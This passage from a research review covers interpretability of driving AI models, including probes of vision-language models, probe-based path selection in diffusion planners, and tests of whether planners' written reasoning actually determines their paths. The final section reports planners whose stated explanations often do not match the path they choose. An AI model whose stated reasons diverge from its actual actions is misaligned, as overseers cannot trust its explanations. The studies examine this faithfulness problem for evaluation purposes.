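- **Position:** In the image encoder, probes on the average of all patches could barely tell which of a truck's blinkers was on. At short distances, accuracy rose from about 10% to 90% of the way from guessing to perfect within one or two middle layers of the language model.
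- **Direction of movement:** Probes could not reliably read a pedestrian's walking direction from any layer when they used the average of all patches. When they received the left and right parts of the image separately, the encoder gave some information at 5 metres, but it became harder to read in later layers.

The researchers then compared the models' own answers with those of a probe on the last layer. This table gives the accuracy in per cent for a general model, Ovis2.5, and for DriveFusionQA, which had extra training on driving. The objects are 5 metres away, except in the question about the side of the road, where they are 10 metres away. Guessing gives an accuracy of 20% on the number of pedestrians and 50% on the other questions.

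| Question | Ovis2.5 answer | Ovis2.5 probe | DriveFusionQA answer | DriveFusionQA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a pedestrian? | 99.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| How many pedestrians? | 86.5 | 88.9 | 83.4 | 82.2 |
| Which blinker is on? | 100.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 89.2 |
| Which side of the road? | 98.0 | 99.8 | 63.0 | 99.0 |
| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | 50.0 | 64.9 | 50.0 | 66.6 |
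| Which way is the bicycle moving? | 49.0 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 79.4 |

Neither model has much readable information about the pedestrian's walking direction in its last layer. DriveFusionQA does have information about the blinker, but its answers about the blinker are no better than guessing.

The gap is partly due to how the test works. The probe was trained on 400 examples of each answer, while the model got none. The model also had to give the exact answer word the highest probability among about 150,000 tokens, and near-synonyms can take probability away from that word. A small classifier that Theodoridis and colleagues trained on the output probabilities closed much of the gap in some cases but not in others.

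The researchers also steered the models along the probes' directions to see whether the descriptions changed. Removing a pedestrian from the description worked in at least 94% of valid cases for every model. Changing one pedestrian into two worked in 45 of 48 cases with Ovis2.5 but in only 3 of 38 with DriveFusionQA, although a probe can read the number of pedestrians about equally well from both. DriveFusionQA may not use this number in its descriptions, but the researchers didn't search thoroughly for the best steering settings.

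Probes trained on simulated images also recognised pedestrians in real photographs with 82% to 98% accuracy, so the result for presence is not limited to the simulator. The study did not run this test for position or direction. The models only answered questions and described images, so the study doesn't show how these failures would affect a planned path.

### How early a planner's path quality can be read

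Some planners turn random noise into a path in several steps, much as Orbis 2 generates frames. Different noise leads to different paths, some much better than others. Zhang, Leng and colleagues found in *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) that, after the first step, a linear probe can partly predict how good the final path will be.

The researchers generated 16 paths per scene with each of three planners. For every scene, they subtracted the average representation of the 16 paths, so the probe could use only the differences between them. When NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 used one camera, choosing the path the probe ranked highest gave an average distance from the recorded path of 3.09 metres, compared with 3.76 metres for a random choice, a reduction of 17.8%. With four cameras, the distance fell from 1.98 to 1.72 metres, or 13.4%. Always choosing the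 path closest to the recorded one would have given 1.67 metres with one camera and 0.68 metres with four. Probes trained on shuffled quality scores did worse than random choice.

The probe is much better at avoiding bad paths than at ranking all of them. It put pairs of paths in the right order 64.7% of the time for Alpamayo with one camera and 59.2% with four. For the other two planners, HDP and ReCogDrive-IL, the figures were 55.6% and 48.7%. ReCogDrive-IL's figure is slightly worse than guessing, yet the chosen paths still scored about one point higher out of 100 than random ones. This can happen because misordering two nearly equal paths counts as much in the ranking as misordering a good path and a terrible one.

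The probe may partly detect how typical a path is. Choosing the finished path closest to the average of all 16 gave 3.21 metres with one camera and 1.65 with four, and only the four-camera result was better than the probe's. But that method has to finish all 16 paths, which takes 160 network evaluations because Alpamayo needs ten steps per path. Using the probe takes 25, with one for the first step of each path and nine more to finish the chosen one.

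In a simulator, Alpamayo made more progress and left the road less often with this selection method, but its collision rate rose slightly, from 13.3% to 13.7% with one camera and from 4.0% to 4.7% with four. Zhang and colleagues stress that being able to read a path's quality doesn't mean the planner estimates or uses it.

### Extra outputs as explanations

Researchers more often make planners explainable by training them to produce extra outputs that people can check, such as a map of occupied space, forecasts of other vehicles' movements or a written description. Gagvani and colleagues point out that these outputs show what can be extracted from a planner's representations but don't identify the features it uses to choose a path. A planner could mark a pedestrian correctly on its occupancy map and still not use that information to choose its path.

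Training a planner to produce an extra output can also create the structure that the output displays. The Purdue planner has an extra output for depth, which trains some of its layers to preserve distances. Finding depth information in those layers would therefore be weak evidence of what the planner learned from human driving.

Editing an occupancy map can't change the path if the map is only a side output, but editing a sparse feature can. Written reasons are easier to test than occupancy maps because many planners generate the text first and then use it to compute the path. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) calls a planner mechanistically faithful only if it computes its action through its stated reasons.

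Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained versions of a planner with different inputs and outputs. They also swapped a contradictory decision from another scene into the full version's reasoning. These are the driving scores out of 100 in simulation over three seconds:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full version, with images, written reasoning, route and past movement | 92.4 |
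| Without written reasoning | 92.6 |
| Without written reasoning or images | 92.5 |
| Without route or past movement | 79.2 |
| Full version with a contradictory decision | 92.2 |

The written reasoning evidently had almost no effect on the score. But a planner without a camera scored equally well, which shows that a planner can do well on this test mostly by continuing the car's current movement. The test is therefore poorly suited to measuring the benefits of reasoning.

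In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of four planners and measured how the path itself changed, subtracting the effect of merely rephrasing the reasoning. Changing the meaning had the largest effect in Alpamayo 1.5, where rewriting the decision moved the path by an average of 0.64 metres, about a fifth of the change from blanking the cameras. In two other planners, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler generally had more effect than changing its meaning.

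Even without edits, Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the side named in its text in 71 of 155 scenes, compared with 187 of 202 for AutoVLA on one of its two test sets. The measure somewhat understates how often Alpamayo's path matches its text, because a car that moves slightly left on a road bending right still ends up on the right. But the median endpoints of its "left" and "right" paths were only 1 centimetre apart, and bends in the road are unlikely to explain such a small difference.

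Similarly, *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found that models with better answers about what causes a car to stop or drive on were not better at adapting their planned path to a hypothetical change in the scene.

Manalu and colleagues also removed the object named in the text from the camera images. The new explanations no longer mentioned it, so the text responds to what is in the scene. But the new path did not always match the manoeuvre described in the new explanation.
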